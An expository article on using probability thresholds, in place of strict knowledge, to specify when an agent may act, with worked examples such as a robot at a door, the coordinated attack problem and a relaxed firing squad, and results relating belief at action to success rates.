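# Probability thresholds as specifications for acting only when probably safe

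## From knowing that an action is safe to judging it probably safe

A specification states how a system must behave, and many specifications allow an action only under a certain condition. A cash machine may pay out only if the customer's account is in credit, and a robot may enter a room only if nobody is inside. These conditions are about the world, but the machine has only the readings and messages it has received, and these often don't settle whether the condition holds. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied this problem with logics of knowledge, which describe what an agent (anything that receives information and chooses actions) can conclude from the information it has.

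The strict rule lets an agent act only when it knows that the action is safe. An agent with imperfect information may then never act. A weaker rule, the belief threshold rule, lets it act when the probability of safety, given its information, is at least some threshold θ, such as 0.95. Limiting the probability of harm to C gives the same rule with θ = 1 − C. Zamir and Moses (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Knowing* that courts already do something similar. A criminal judge convicts only on a very strong belief in guilt, while a civil claim in the UK succeeds on the balance of probabilities, a threshold just above one half.

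### Runs, local states and knowledge

In the formal account, a run is one complete possible history, step by step. At each moment of a run, each agent has a local state, which is all the information it has at that moment, such as the contents of its memory or a list of everything it has observed so far. A system is the set of all runs that could occur, and a point is a particular moment in a particular run.

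An agent knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point, in any run of the system, where the agent has the same local state. If the fact is false at even one of those points, the agent does not know it. This definition applies even to a ten-line program with no mind, because an outside observer can determine what the program's local state rules out. Researchers still use the framework for practical problems. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024), for example, models vehicles at a road junction with runs and local states.

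The demand for knowledge can look like an extra precaution. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proved that it follows from the plain condition. Suppose a cash machine must pay only customers in credit, and suppose it pays Alice without knowing that she is in credit. By the definition of knowledge, some possible run contains a point at which the machine has exactly the same local state and the customer has no credit. A machine that chooses its actions from its local state pays at that point too, and so breaks the specification. Any machine that never breaks it must therefore know, whenever it pays, that the customer is in credit. Moses calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. As a formula, required to hold at every point of every run, the knowledge rule is

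does(α) → K(safe)

where α is the action, does(α) means that the agent is performing it, and K means that the agent knows.

The same example shows the drawback of requiring the machine to know that paying is safe. If Alice asks for a modest sum when the line to the bank is down, the machine has to refuse her, even though she has plenty of money and paying her would do no harm. It cannot distinguish her case from that of a customer with an empty account.

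### A robot at a door

A robot outside a closed room may enter only if the room is empty. Before any observation, the probability that the room is empty is 0.8. The robot takes one sensor reading, which is "empty" with probability 0.95 if the room is empty and 0.1 if someone is inside. Ignoring what the robot does next, there are four possible runs.

| Room | Reading | Probability of the run |
|---|---|---|
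| Empty | "empty" | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Empty | "occupied" | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Occupied | "empty" | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| Occupied | "occupied" | 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 |

Under the knowledge rule, this robot never enters the room. After an "empty" reading, two runs are compatible with its local state, and in one of them somebody is in the room. More readings would not help, because an occupied room can produce any finite string of "empty" readings, even if a long string is improbable.

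To say how improbable, the model needs a probability distribution over runs. van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, give the construction in full. A probabilistic interpreted system consists of a set of runs, a list of which basic facts hold at which points, and a probability space for each agent at each point. The probability spaces could in principle be anything. In the version that matters for the threshold rule they all come from one prior, a probability distribution over runs before any agent has observed anything. To find an agent's probabilities at a point, take the runs compatible with its local state and condition the prior on that set. For a fact φ and a local state ℓ, the agent's belief is

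β(φ) = μ(φ holds when the agent is in ℓ | the agent is in ℓ at some moment)

where μ is the prior and the bar means "given that". All agents share the prior, so two of them can differ in belief only because they have different information.

The construction assumes that every local state that can occur has positive prior probability, since conditioning divides by that probability. It also assumes that the system is synchronous, meaning that each agent always knows the time. A given local state then occurs at most once in any run, so each point the agent considers possible corresponds to a different run. Without a clock, the same local state could recur at several moments of a single run, and it would be unclear how to divide that run's probability among them.

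For the robot the arithmetic is short. The runs with an "empty" reading have total probability 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78, and the room is empty in 0.76 of that, so belief is 0.76/0.78, or about 0.974. After an "occupied" reading it is 0.04/0.22, about 0.18. The belief threshold rule, again required at every point of every run, is

does(α) → β(safe) ≥ θ

The robot may enter after an "empty" reading if θ = 0.95, but not if θ = 0.99. Raising the threshold by 0.04 therefore reduces the chance of acting, which is the probability that the robot's information ever permits entry, from 0.78 to zero.

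"Safe" can refer to different kinds of fact. Zamir and Moses distinguish transient facts, such as "the room is empty", which can hold at one moment of a run and fail at the next, from facts about the whole run, such as "nobody ever gets hurt". The rule works with either, as long as the specification makes clear which kind is meant. The robot is uncertain about the present, because it doesn't know whether there is already a hazard behind the door. Much engineering work on probability thresholds deals with a different uncertainty. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, describes a probabilistic shield, which blocks an action when the probability that it leads to harm is too high. There the agent sees the current state exactly but doesn't know whether an unsafe state will follow within a set number of steps.

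The logic that combines the two operators comes from Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's "Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability" (1994). *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019) describes how Fagin and Halpern added formulas that compare weighted sums of probabilities with a number to the language of knowledge, and gave axioms that suffice to prove every valid formula. Such a language can express "φ is at least twice as likely as ψ" and "Alice knows that Bob's probability for φ is at least 0.9". Part of the motivation was that agents in many practical systems cannot attain common knowledge (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on), so designers needed something weaker for agents to coordinate on. The approach is still in use in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), which has an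 operator for the statement that an adversary gives a fact a probability of at most s.

### What changes when belief replaces knowledge

The most obvious loss in moving from knowledge to probable belief is the guarantee of truth. Anything an agent knows is true, because the actual run is always among the runs compatible with its local state, but an agent can believe something to a high degree and be wrong. In the third run of the table, the robot reads "empty" and believes to degree 0.974 that nobody is inside. With θ = 0.95, it follows its rule correctly by entering, but finds someone there.

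*Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) offers a way to read the threshold as betting odds, which makes such failures less surprising because even a bettor with good odds loses some bets. An agent that pays p dollars for a bet that returns q dollars if φ is true expects a profit exactly when its probability for φ exceeds p/q, so a threshold sets the odds at which the agent will bet. At a probability of 0.974, the robot would gain on average by paying 95 dollars for a bet that returns 100, and lose on average by paying 99.

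Setting θ = 1 is equivalent to requiring knowledge when every compatible run has positive probability, but not in general. In *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, Halpern (2013) calls an agent certain of a fact when the fact has probability 1, and shows that, for a single fixed probability distribution, the worlds in which an agent is certain of something false have total probability 0. If every world has positive probability, there are no such worlds, and certainty obeys the same axioms as knowledge. The same reasoning applies to runs. If β(φ) = 1 and every compatible run has positive probability, then φ is true in every compatible run, which is the definition of knowing φ. Zamir and Moses work with finite systems in which every possible step has positive probability, so in their systems the knowledge rule is the belief threshold rule at θ = 1.

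The equivalence between certainty and knowledge can fail in infinite systems. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. Heads eventually comes up with probability 1, but the system also includes the run in which every toss lands tails, which has probability 0. An agent waiting for the first toss is therefore certain that heads will come up but does not know it. Certainty and knowledge still agree in an infinite system if it has countably many runs and each has positive probability. The equivalence can also fail in a finite system if its designer lists a run as possible but gives it a prior probability of zero.

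A loss that matters more in practice arises when conditions are combined. If an agent knows that the room is empty and knows that the floor is dry, it knows both together. If it instead believes each to degree at least θ, each condition fails with probability at most 1 − θ, so at least one fails with probability at most 2(1 − θ). This guarantees only a belief of at least 2θ − 1 in the pair. At θ = 0.95 that is 0.90, which is below the threshold. The bound is exact when the two failures never occur together. With n conditions it becomes 1 − n(1 − θ), which at θ = 0.95 reaches zero with twenty conditions. This worst case can happen. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket will lose with probability 0.99, but the probability that all of them lose is 0. A designer who splits "safe" into a checklist and applies θ to every item has therefore specified something weaker, possibly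 much weaker, than θ applied to the whole list, so the threshold should apply to the conjunction.

The robot can follow the belief threshold rule, as it can the knowledge rule, using only its local state. It cannot directly follow "enter only if the room is empty", because emptiness is not part of that state. Belief is a function of the local state, so β has the same value at all the points the robot cannot tell apart, and the robot therefore knows what its belief is. The program does not need to calculate anything at the door, because the designer can work out beforehand which readings meet the threshold and store the answer as a table with two entries.

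This depends on having one prior over all the runs. In the general logic, an agent may be unsure which probabilities are correct. Tomović and colleagues describe an agent that considers two scenarios possible, one giving an event probability 1/2 and the other 1/4, so it knows only that the probability is at least 1/4. If the two scenarios have equal prior weight, the single-prior construction averages them to a belief of 3/8. A threshold of 0.3 then permits the action if it applies to the averaged belief, but forbids it if the agent must know that the probability meets the threshold. Both requirements are reasonable, and a specification that requires only that an action be "probably safe" doesn't determine which one applies.

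### Three requirements that share a number

A requirement such as "95 percent safe" can mean at least three things. The belief threshold rule constrains the agent's belief at every point where it acts. Zamir and Moses study another requirement, which they call a probabilistic constraint and which a more descriptive name would call a success-rate constraint: among the runs in which the agent takes the action, the action is safe with probability at least p. In symbols,

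μ(safe when α is performed | α is performed) ≥ p

They state it for actions that occur at most once in a run, and a designer can apply it to repeated actions by labelling them ("enter room 7"). Finally, a bound on whole runs requires that, with at least a given probability, nothing unsafe happens during the run.

The robot can satisfy some of these and fail others. The table compares four ways of behaving. The last has twenty independent rooms, with one reading at each door.

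| Behaviour | Lowest belief at any entry | Probability that an entered room is empty | Probability that the whole run is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room, enters after "empty" only | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| One room, enters after "empty" and, at random, after one "occupied" reading in ten | 0.182 | 0.953 | 0.962 |
| One room, enters only after "occupied", at random one time in four | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.955 |
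| Twenty rooms, enters after every "empty" | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.668 |

With all three limits set at 0.95, the robot in the second row passes on success rate because its many well-founded entries offset the reckless ones, in which it walks into a room that it believes, to degree 0.82, to be occupied. Zamir and Moses prove that, given an independence condition between the fact and the action, an agent whose belief meets the threshold whenever it acts also achieves that success rate.

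The third row comfortably passes the whole-run bound, although the robot's behavior is perverse. Runs in which the robot stays outside count as harmless, so a robot that seldom acts can pass even if it acts badly when it does. The fourth row fails the bound, although every entry is as well supported as in the first row. About one run in three includes a collision, because a risk of 0.02 per door accumulates over twenty doors. To keep the probability of a collision-free run at 0.95, the risk per door would have to fall to about 0.0026.

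The choice of requirement depends on whom it is meant to protect. Someone in a particular room benefits little from a good average over other rooms, so they have reason to ask for the belief threshold rule. The owner of a building with twenty rooms has reason to want the whole-run bound as well.

### Why one run cannot settle the matter

Suppose an inspector watches the robot once. The room is empty, the reading is "empty", and the robot enters without incident. Did the robot comply with the belief threshold rule at θ = 0.95?

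With the sensor described above, the robot's belief that the room was empty met the threshold, at 0.974. If a worse sensor reads "empty" in an occupied room with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, and nothing else changes, the run the inspector watched still has probability 0.76. But the probability of the run with an occupied room and an "empty" reading rises from 0.02 to 0.06, so belief after an "empty" reading falls to 0.76/0.82, about 0.927, and the same entry is now a violation. With a perfect sensor, which never reads "empty" in an occupied room, the system would not contain that second run, and the robot would know that the room was empty. Changing the prior can also change the verdict, and in every case the difference comes from runs that did not happen.

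Seeing an accident would not give the inspector better evidence, because the robot with the original sensor still complies when it enters an occupied room after an "empty" reading.

The same is true of the knowledge rule, as an example from Moses shows. Four agents in a line each hold a number, and Agent 1 must print the largest and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives a message from Agent 2 with the value 100. If every agent passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received from further down the line, Agent 1 knows that the maximum is 100 and may print it. If Agent 2 reports only its own number, Agent 3 might hold 150, so Agent 1 must wait. Agent 1 receives the same message in both systems, and the four agents may hold the same numbers. An inspector therefore has to know what the other agents would have sent if their numbers had been different to decide whether Agent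 1 was entitled to print.

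## Coordinated attack: whose information the probability should reflect

The robot at the door had only its own sensor reading, so that was clearly the information to condition on. When several agents act together, or when someone else decides when an agent gets its chance to act, other parties know things the agent doesn't. The agent's own information is then less obviously the right basis for a guarantee.

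Computer scientists worked much of this out on one example, the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, Jim Gray formalized it in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. The same problem arises in databases when two machines must either both carry out a transaction or both drop it, and the network between them loses messages.

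*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) uses a version of the coordinated attack problem in which generals A and B camp on two hills above an enemy. They win if both attack at dawn and the enemy is unprepared. Any other attack fails. Only A learns whether the enemy is prepared, and the generals communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture.

No plan can produce joint attacks and also rule out every failure. Suppose a plan did both, and that in some run the generals attack together. If the enemy had captured the last messenger to arrive, his sender would have had the same local state and would still have attacked, so the other general would have had to attack too. The same argument applies to the messenger before him, and so on, until neither general has received anything and both still attack. But if B attacks after hearing nothing, B also attacks when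 the enemy is prepared and A has sent no word.

Halpern and Moses (1990) generalized this in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* by showing that perfectly coordinated action requires common knowledge, which agents cannot attain when message delivery is not guaranteed. The generals can still aim to coordinate with high probability, but "with high probability" can mean several things.

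### Betting against someone who has seen the coin

Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, asked what it should mean for an agent to believe something with probability 0.99. Earlier papers had computed such probabilities in incompatible ways. The disagreement arises even for a fair coin that someone else has tossed and looked at. On one view, the agent should give heads a probability of 1/2, since it has learned nothing since the toss. On the other, the coin has landed, so the probability is now 0 or 1 and the agent doesn't know which.

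Halpern and Tuttle use a betting game to decide whose information the probability should reflect. An opponent offers the agent a one-dollar bet that pays a stated sum if a fact φ is true. The agent accepts whenever the sum is at least 1/α dollars, where α is the probability it claims for φ. The opponent may base its offers on anything in its own local state. The bet is safe if the agent at least breaks even on average, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

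With α = 1/2, the agent accepts any offer of two dollars or more on heads. An opponent can exploit this only if they have seen the coin. They can then make the offer only when it shows tails, and the agent loses its dollar every time. Demanding better odds doesn't help, because this opponent can offer a thousand dollars on heads just as safely.

So both answers about the coin are correct, for different opponents. In general, the probability that makes the bet safe is conditioned on the combined knowledge of the agent and the opponent. The agent usually can't compute this probability, since it depends on the opponent's information. It needs to know only that the probability is at least α, meaning that it is at least α at every point compatible with the agent's local state. Belief β, which conditions on the agent's information alone, corresponds to an opponent who knows nothing that the agent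 doesn't. Zamir and Moses identify their notion of belief with this one, which Halpern and Tuttle call the posterior assignment.

### Three adversaries

The opponent's knowledge is one of three things that Halpern and Tuttle put in the hands of an adversary. Another is any choice that has no probability attached. Suppose A attacks on an order from headquarters, and nobody has any idea how often headquarters gives such orders. Then there is no prior over runs, and B, having heard nothing, has no well-defined belief about whether A will attack. The remedy is to imagine an adversary who fixes all such choices in advance. Once they are fixed, only chance events remain, and the system splits into several systems, each with its own prior. A guarantee then has to hold in all of them. (Designers who can at least narrow down the possible priors have gentler options.)

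The remaining adversary chooses when the agent bets, which matters if the agent has no clock. For example, someone tosses a fair coin ten times, once a minute, and the agent doesn't know how many tosses have taken place. If the bet takes place at a fixed minute, the probability that the latest toss landed heads is 1/2. If an adversary can watch the tosses and pick the minute, it can choose a moment just after tails in every run except the one with ten heads, which lowers the probability to 1/1024. By choosing moments just after heads instead, it can raise the probability to 1023/1024. In a synchronous system the agent always knows the time, so this adversary has nothing to choose.

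### Ten messengers and one report

Halpern and Tuttle apply this to a version of coordinated attack in which each messenger has an independent chance of 1/2 of getting through. General A tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, A decides to attack and sends ten messengers to tell B. If it lands tails, A sends no messengers and does not attack. B attacks if at least one messenger arrives. B also sends one messenger back to report whether B has heard of an attack, but A follows the coin whatever the report contains. A second protocol is the same except that B sends no report.

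Coordination here means that both generals attack or neither does. It fails only if the coin lands heads and the enemy captures all ten messengers, which has probability 1/2 × 1/1024 = 1/2048 in either protocol. The two protocols are therefore equally good when judged before the run begins, but they differ once the generals have information.

| What the probability of coordination is conditioned on | Lowest value with B's report | Lowest value without it |
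|---|---|---|
| Nothing (judged before the run) | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| The general's own information | 0 | 0.9990 |
| Everything that has happened so far | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the middle row comes from runs in which A tosses heads and then receives a report that no news arrived. A is then certain that B will stay in camp, but attacks anyway. This happens about once in 4,000 runs, so it hardly affects the average, but it violates the belief threshold rule at every θ above zero. Without the report, A's belief after heads stays at 1023/1024. If B hears nothing, the coin probably landed tails, and B's belief in coordination is 1024/1025.

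A can comply with a safety rule by receiving less information, which looks odd. The problem is that A ignores the report, and a better fix is to let A call off the attack on hearing that no news arrived. Coordination then fails only if the enemy also captures the report, which halves the probability of failure to 1/4096, and both generals' beliefs stay above 0.99.

The bottom row corresponds to an opponent who knows the entire past. In these protocols, the outcome is settled once the last messenger has arrived or been captured, so the probability of coordination is then 0 or 1. A plan that keeps this probability at 0.99 or more at every point must therefore never fail, and the classic argument shows that nobody attacks under such a plan. A's bet on coordination is unsafe in both protocols even against a less informed opponent, B, who knows whether a messenger arrived.

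B's belief also depends on A deciding by coin toss. If headquarters decides for A and orders an attack with probability q, B's belief in coordination after hearing nothing is (1 − q)/(1 − q + q/1024). This stays at 0.99 or above as long as q is below about 0.91. If q is unknown and the guarantee has to cover the case in which headquarters always orders an attack, then in that case coordination is certain to fail whenever B hears nothing.

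### Who controls the opportunity to act

Under a safety rule, somebody often decides when the agent gets an opportunity to act. That person is in the same position as the opponent who decides when to offer a bet, even though nobody is betting against the agent.

Suppose the robot again has a belief of 0.974 that the room is empty after an "empty" reading, but a dispatcher now controls the lock. If the dispatcher can see into the room and unlocks the door only when someone is inside, every entry ends in a collision, although the sensor works as before. A dispatcher with less information does less damage. For example, if he has only a second, independent sensor of the same make and unlocks the door only when it reads "occupied", the room is empty in 0.038/(0.038 + 0.018), or about 68 percent, of the runs in which the robot enters.

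The belief threshold rule can handle this if the designer knows how the dispatcher behaves. The unlocked door becomes part of the robot's local state, and conditioning on it gives a belief of 0.68, which is below θ = 0.95, so the robot stays outside. The rule runs into trouble when the designer leaves the dispatcher out of the model or doesn't know his policy. A guarantee that holds against every policy must also condition on what the dispatcher knows. If he can see the room, the probability that it is empty is 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero requires the robot to know that the room is empty, and the robot never enters.

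Assuming a well-informed adversary therefore has a real drawback, and it would be excessive for a robot whose doors open on a fixed timetable. It would be reasonable where attackers choose the inputs. Either way, beliefs held with probability 0.99 are correct in 99 cases out of 100 only if the cases reach the agent in the proportions that the prior assumes.

### When both generals must meet the threshold

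Michael Fischer and Lenore Zuck linked belief to success in coordinated attack in 1988. As Zamir and Moses report the result, if a deterministic protocol guarantees that an attack is coordinated with probability p, then A's average belief that B is attacking, taken over the occasions when A attacks, is at least p. A's belief during a particular attack can be far from this average, as in the protocol with B's report. In 1023 of every 2048 cases where A attacks, it has received good news and believes to degree 1 that B is attacking. In 1024 cases the report is lost and A's belief is 1023/1024. In the remaining case its belief is 0. The average is 1023/1024, which equals the rate at which A's attacks succeed. Zamir and Moses observe that Fischer and Zuck's condition on the average is equivalent to the success-rate constraint, and they prove a general version of the equality.

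Requiring each general to meet a threshold at every attack is much more demanding, because each general's belief is about what the other will do, which depends on the other's belief. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a concept from game theory that fits this situation. A fact is common p-belief if all the agents give it a probability of p or more, all of them give the statement that they do so a probability of p or more too, and so on without end. An equivalent definition, which is easier to check, uses p-evident events. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it occurs. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event has occurred and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event occurs.

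Suppose both generals follow the belief threshold rule, with "safe" meaning a joint attack on an unprepared enemy. Whenever such an attack happens, both generals are attacking, so each must give it a probability of at least θ. This makes the joint attack θ-evident, and so common θ-belief whenever it occurs. If the generals' way of communicating can never produce common θ-belief, they can never attack successfully while following the rule.

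Morris and Shin show that a seemingly careful way of communicating has this defect. Let δ be the probability that the enemy is prepared and ε the smaller probability that the enemy captures any given messenger. If the enemy is unprepared, A sends word to B, B confirms, A confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger is captured. A general whose last message goes unanswered knows that the enemy captured either his messenger or the one carrying the reply. A reply is sent only if his messenger arrives, so he gives the capture of his own messenger a probability of 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half.

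Each general in their model gains 1 from a successful attack and loses M from a failed one, so attacking is worthwhile only if he believes it will succeed with probability at least M/(M + 1), which is 0.99 when M = 99. At any threshold above one half, B will not attack without a message, because the enemy is then probably prepared. A will not attack without a confirmation, because B has then probably received nothing. B will not attack after only one message, because A has then probably received no confirmation. The same argument applies to every number of messages, so neither general ever attacks. Even after dozens of messengers have arrived, giving the generals dozens of levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, the enemy's unpreparedness is not common p-belief for any p of one half or more.

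A single message with no confirmation works far better. If the message arrives, it is common (1 − ε)-belief that the enemy is unprepared. A attacks after sending the message, and B attacks after receiving it. With ε = 0.01, both satisfy a threshold of 0.99. They attack together with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ε).

Even with the endless confirmations, the generals could achieve the same rate by carrying out a plan fixed beforehand, in which A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared and B attacks after one message. But with ε = 0.01, A would get no confirmation in about 2 percent of the cases with an unprepared enemy, and would then have to attack while thinking it slightly more likely than not that B would stay behind. Morris and Shin argue that processors, unlike people with interests of their own, can be relied on to follow such a plan, so computer scientists seldom need common p-belief. That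 is right if the specification is a success rate, but if it sets a probability threshold for every attack, common p-belief is needed again, however reliably the processors follow the plan.

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, objects that models of this kind predict inaction where attacking would be rational, and he rejects their implicit assumption that the agents' rationality is common knowledge. The objection is serious if the models are meant to describe human generals. It has less force against the threshold rule as a specification, because the proof that the rule implies common θ-belief depends only on which runs a system contains, not on how the agents reason.

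### When an adversary chooses which messages to lose

In all these calculations each messenger had a known chance of getting through. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (June 2026) drops that assumption. Any number of processes exchange messages for R rounds, and each must then decide 1 (attack) or 0 (stay). Every process starts with an input of 0 or 1. If any input is 0, all must decide 0, and if all inputs are 1 and every message arrives, all must decide 1. An adversary chooses the inputs and which messages are lost, without seeing the processes' coin flips. The aim is to keep the probability of disagreement below some ε whatever the adversary does.

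George Varghese and Nancy Lynch published an algorithm for this in 1996. One process draws a secret key k at random from 1 to R and attaches it to its messages. Each process tracks an information level, which starts at 0 and rises to n + 1 once the process has heard that all the others have reached level n. At the end, a process decides 1 if it knows the key, knows that all inputs are 1, and has a level of at least k. Final levels differ by at most one, so at most one value of k can make the processes disagree, and the probability of this is at most 1/R.

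The 2026 paper proves that these levels measure nested knowledge exactly. A process at level 1 knows all the inputs. At level 2 it also knows that everyone knows them, and each further level adds one more "everyone knows". The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than 1/R in the worst case. Varghese and Lynch's earlier lower bound was 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap.

The proof compares executions that one process cannot tell apart. When all inputs are 1, a process that receives every message may have to decide 1 with certainty, while a process that receives nothing must decide 0, because some other input might be 0. A chain of executions connects these two cases. Neighbouring executions look identical to one of two processes, so that process decides 1 with the same probability in both. Within any single execution, the two processes' probabilities of deciding 1 can differ by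 at most ε, the allowed probability of disagreement. The probability must rise from 0 to 1 along the chain in R steps of at most ε, so ε is at least 1/R.

Ten messengers, each with an independent even chance of getting through, kept the failure rate below one in a thousand. Against this adversary, ten rounds leave a worst-case disagreement probability of one in ten, and reducing it to one in a hundred takes a hundred rounds. Restricting the adversary could lower this probability considerably. If at least one message gets through in every round, the paper's lower bound for R rounds falls to a constant times 3⁻ᴿ, although the paper gives no algorithm that achieves this bound.

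The figure 1/R is a probability from the adversary's point of view, with inputs and losses fixed and only the coin flips random. It is not any process's belief. The losses are given no probabilities, so the processes have no β to compare with a threshold. Suppose the adversary lets the process that holds the key hear from everyone but destroys all messages to the others. That process reaches level 1 and the others stay at 0, so it attacks only if k = 1. This happens with probability 1/R, as the theorem allows, and whenever it does, the process attacks alone.

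## The relaxed firing squad: belief at the moment of action and how often the action succeeds

When messages have a known chance of getting lost, agents have definite beliefs again, so we can compare an agent's belief when it acts with how often the action succeeds. Zamir and Moses make this comparison for protocols in general, starting from an example with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice begins with a variable, "go", which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 0, neither agent may fire. If it is 1, they should try to fire at the same moment, and the probability that both fire, given that Alice fires, must be at least 0.95. The channel loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and never delivers one late.

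As in the two generals problem, no protocol can bring about joint firing and also guarantee that nobody ever fires alone. The specification therefore requires only a minimum success rate, which is why the problem is called "relaxed".

In the first round of the protocol, Alice sends Bob two messages if go is 1. In the second, Bob replies "Yes" if at least one message has reached him and "No" otherwise. In the third, Alice fires if go is 1, whatever she has heard, and Bob fires if he replied "Yes".

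The channel loses both of Alice's messages with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so Bob joins in 99 percent of the runs in which Alice fires. This is well above what the specification requires. Alice's belief that Bob is firing depends on what she has heard from him.

| Alice hears | Share of the runs in which she fires | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
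| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

If she hears nothing, she knows that the channel lost Bob's reply. The channel is equally likely to lose a "Yes" or a "No", so her belief stays at 0.99.

After a "No", Alice fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. Zamir and Moses, who don't recommend this protocol, took their example from Halpern and Tuttle's version of coordinated attack, where a general ignores bad news in the same way. If Alice instead holds her fire after a "No", the agents fire together exactly as often as before, and Alice fires alone in only 0.1 percent of the runs with go = 1, down from 1 percent. Her success rate rises to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.99899.

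Alice should not be stricter still. At a threshold of 0.995 she could fire only after a "Yes", and her success rate would be 1. But Bob doesn't know whether his "Yes" arrived, so he would fire alone in 9.9 percent of the runs with go = 1. His belief that Alice is firing would be 0.9, down from 1 in the other versions. The specification does not count the runs in which Bob fires alone, because it covers only those in which Alice fires.

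### When acting is itself evidence

Zamir and Moses show that a designer who wants a success rate of p does not guarantee it by imposing the belief threshold rule with θ = p, even with a single agent. This is surprising, because an agent that acts only when success has probability p or more would seem to succeed at least that often.

In their example, the agent performs either action α or action α′, each with probability 1/2. The condition for α is that the agent is *not* performing α, which is absurd as a specification but a legitimate fact about the system. The agent's local state does not reveal which action it will perform, so its belief in the condition is 1/2. With a threshold of 1/2, it complies with the rule every time it performs α, but the condition is always false at that moment, so the success rate is 0.

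A higher threshold would not solve the problem. If the agent performs α with probability 0.01, its belief in the condition is 0.99, and the success rate is still 0.

Zamir and Moses note that the same thing can happen in more natural cases, when the action is to send a message and the condition depends on what the recipient does later. For example, a controller might send a robot the order "enter" with probability 0.01, and sending it counts as safe if the robot stays outside during the next round. Just before the draw, the controller believes to degree 0.99 that the robot will stay outside, but the robot goes in whenever the controller sends the order.

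In both examples the fact that the agent acts is strong evidence against the condition, and β leaves this evidence out. The theorems therefore need an independence condition. A fact φ is local-state independent of an action α if, for every local state ℓ of the agent,

μ(φ and α at ℓ | ℓ) = μ(φ at ℓ | ℓ) × μ(α at ℓ | ℓ)

Once the agent's local state is known, learning that the agent acts does not change the probability of φ. In the coin example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4.

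Zamir and Moses give two situations in which independence is guaranteed. In the first, the agent's local state determines whether it acts, so the action adds no evidence beyond that state. In the second, the history up to that moment already determines whether φ is true. The agent may then choose at random, because its random choice depends only on its local state. The robot that entered after one "occupied" reading in ten is in the second situation, because the room is already empty or occupied when the robot chooses.

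The problem can therefore arise only if the agent randomizes and the condition concerns something not yet settled. A designer can remove it by splitting the step in two, so that the agent first makes its random draw and stores the result in its local state, then acts on it. In the coin example, the agent's belief in the condition would be 0 before it performed α, so the threshold rule would stop it.

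### Why average belief equals the success rate

The main theorem in *Probably Approximately Knowing* is an equation. If φ is local-state independent of α, then the success rate equals the agent's expected belief in φ when it performs α:

μ(φ at α | α) = E[β(φ) at α | α]

Here "φ at α" means that φ holds at the moment the agent performs α, and the expectation is an average over the runs in which the agent performs α.

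The proof needs little more than the law of total probability. Sort the runs in which the agent performs α by its local state when it does. Since it acts at most once in a run, each of these runs belongs to exactly one group. The overall success rate is then the average of the success rates in the groups, weighted by their size:

μ(φ at α | α) = Σ μ(α at ℓ | α) × μ(φ at ℓ | α at ℓ)

where the sum is over the local states ℓ in which the agent ever performs α. By the definition of conditional probability, the success rate in one group is

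μ(φ at ℓ | α at ℓ) = μ(φ and α at ℓ | ℓ) / μ(α at ℓ | ℓ)

By independence, the numerator equals μ(φ at ℓ | ℓ) × μ(α at ℓ | ℓ). The second factor cancels, leaving μ(φ at ℓ | ℓ), which is the agent's belief β(φ) in local state ℓ. The sum is therefore the average of the agent's beliefs, weighted by how often it acts while holding each one.

For Alice, the average is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99. For the robot that sometimes enters after an "occupied" reading, it is (0.78 × 0.974 + 0.022 × 0.182)/0.802, or about 0.953, which matches the success rate found earlier by counting runs.

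Without independence, the equation can fail in either direction. In the coin example, belief in "the agent is not performing α" was 1/2, but the success rate was 0. If the fact is instead "the agent is performing α", belief is still 1/2, but the success rate is 1.

If every belief on which the agent acts is at least p, the average is at least p, so the belief threshold rule secures the success rate when independence holds. Conversely, if the success rate is at least p, the agent must sometimes act on a belief of at least p, because beliefs that are all below p average less than p. If the success rate is 1, every belief on which the agent acts must be 1. In the finite systems that Zamir and Moses consider, this amounts to the principle they started from, that an agent must know any condition its action always requires. Moses had already proved that principle without probabilities. The theorem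 also extends Fischer and Zuck's observation about coordinated attack to other actions and conditions, and to protocols that randomize.

An agent's average belief when it acts therefore does not depend on how much information it has, as long as it acts in the same runs. If Bob never replied, Alice would fire with a belief of 0.99 every time, which is also her average with his replies. This is why B's report in coordinated attack changed A's beliefs but not the success rate of A's attacks.

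### Success without meeting the threshold

Alice meets the threshold of 0.95 in 99.1 percent of the runs in which she fires, but a high success rate does not guarantee that an agent meets its threshold in most of the runs in which it acts. Zamir and Moses prove that for any p below 1 and any ε above 0, there is a system with success rate p in which the agent's belief reaches p in at most a fraction ε of those runs.

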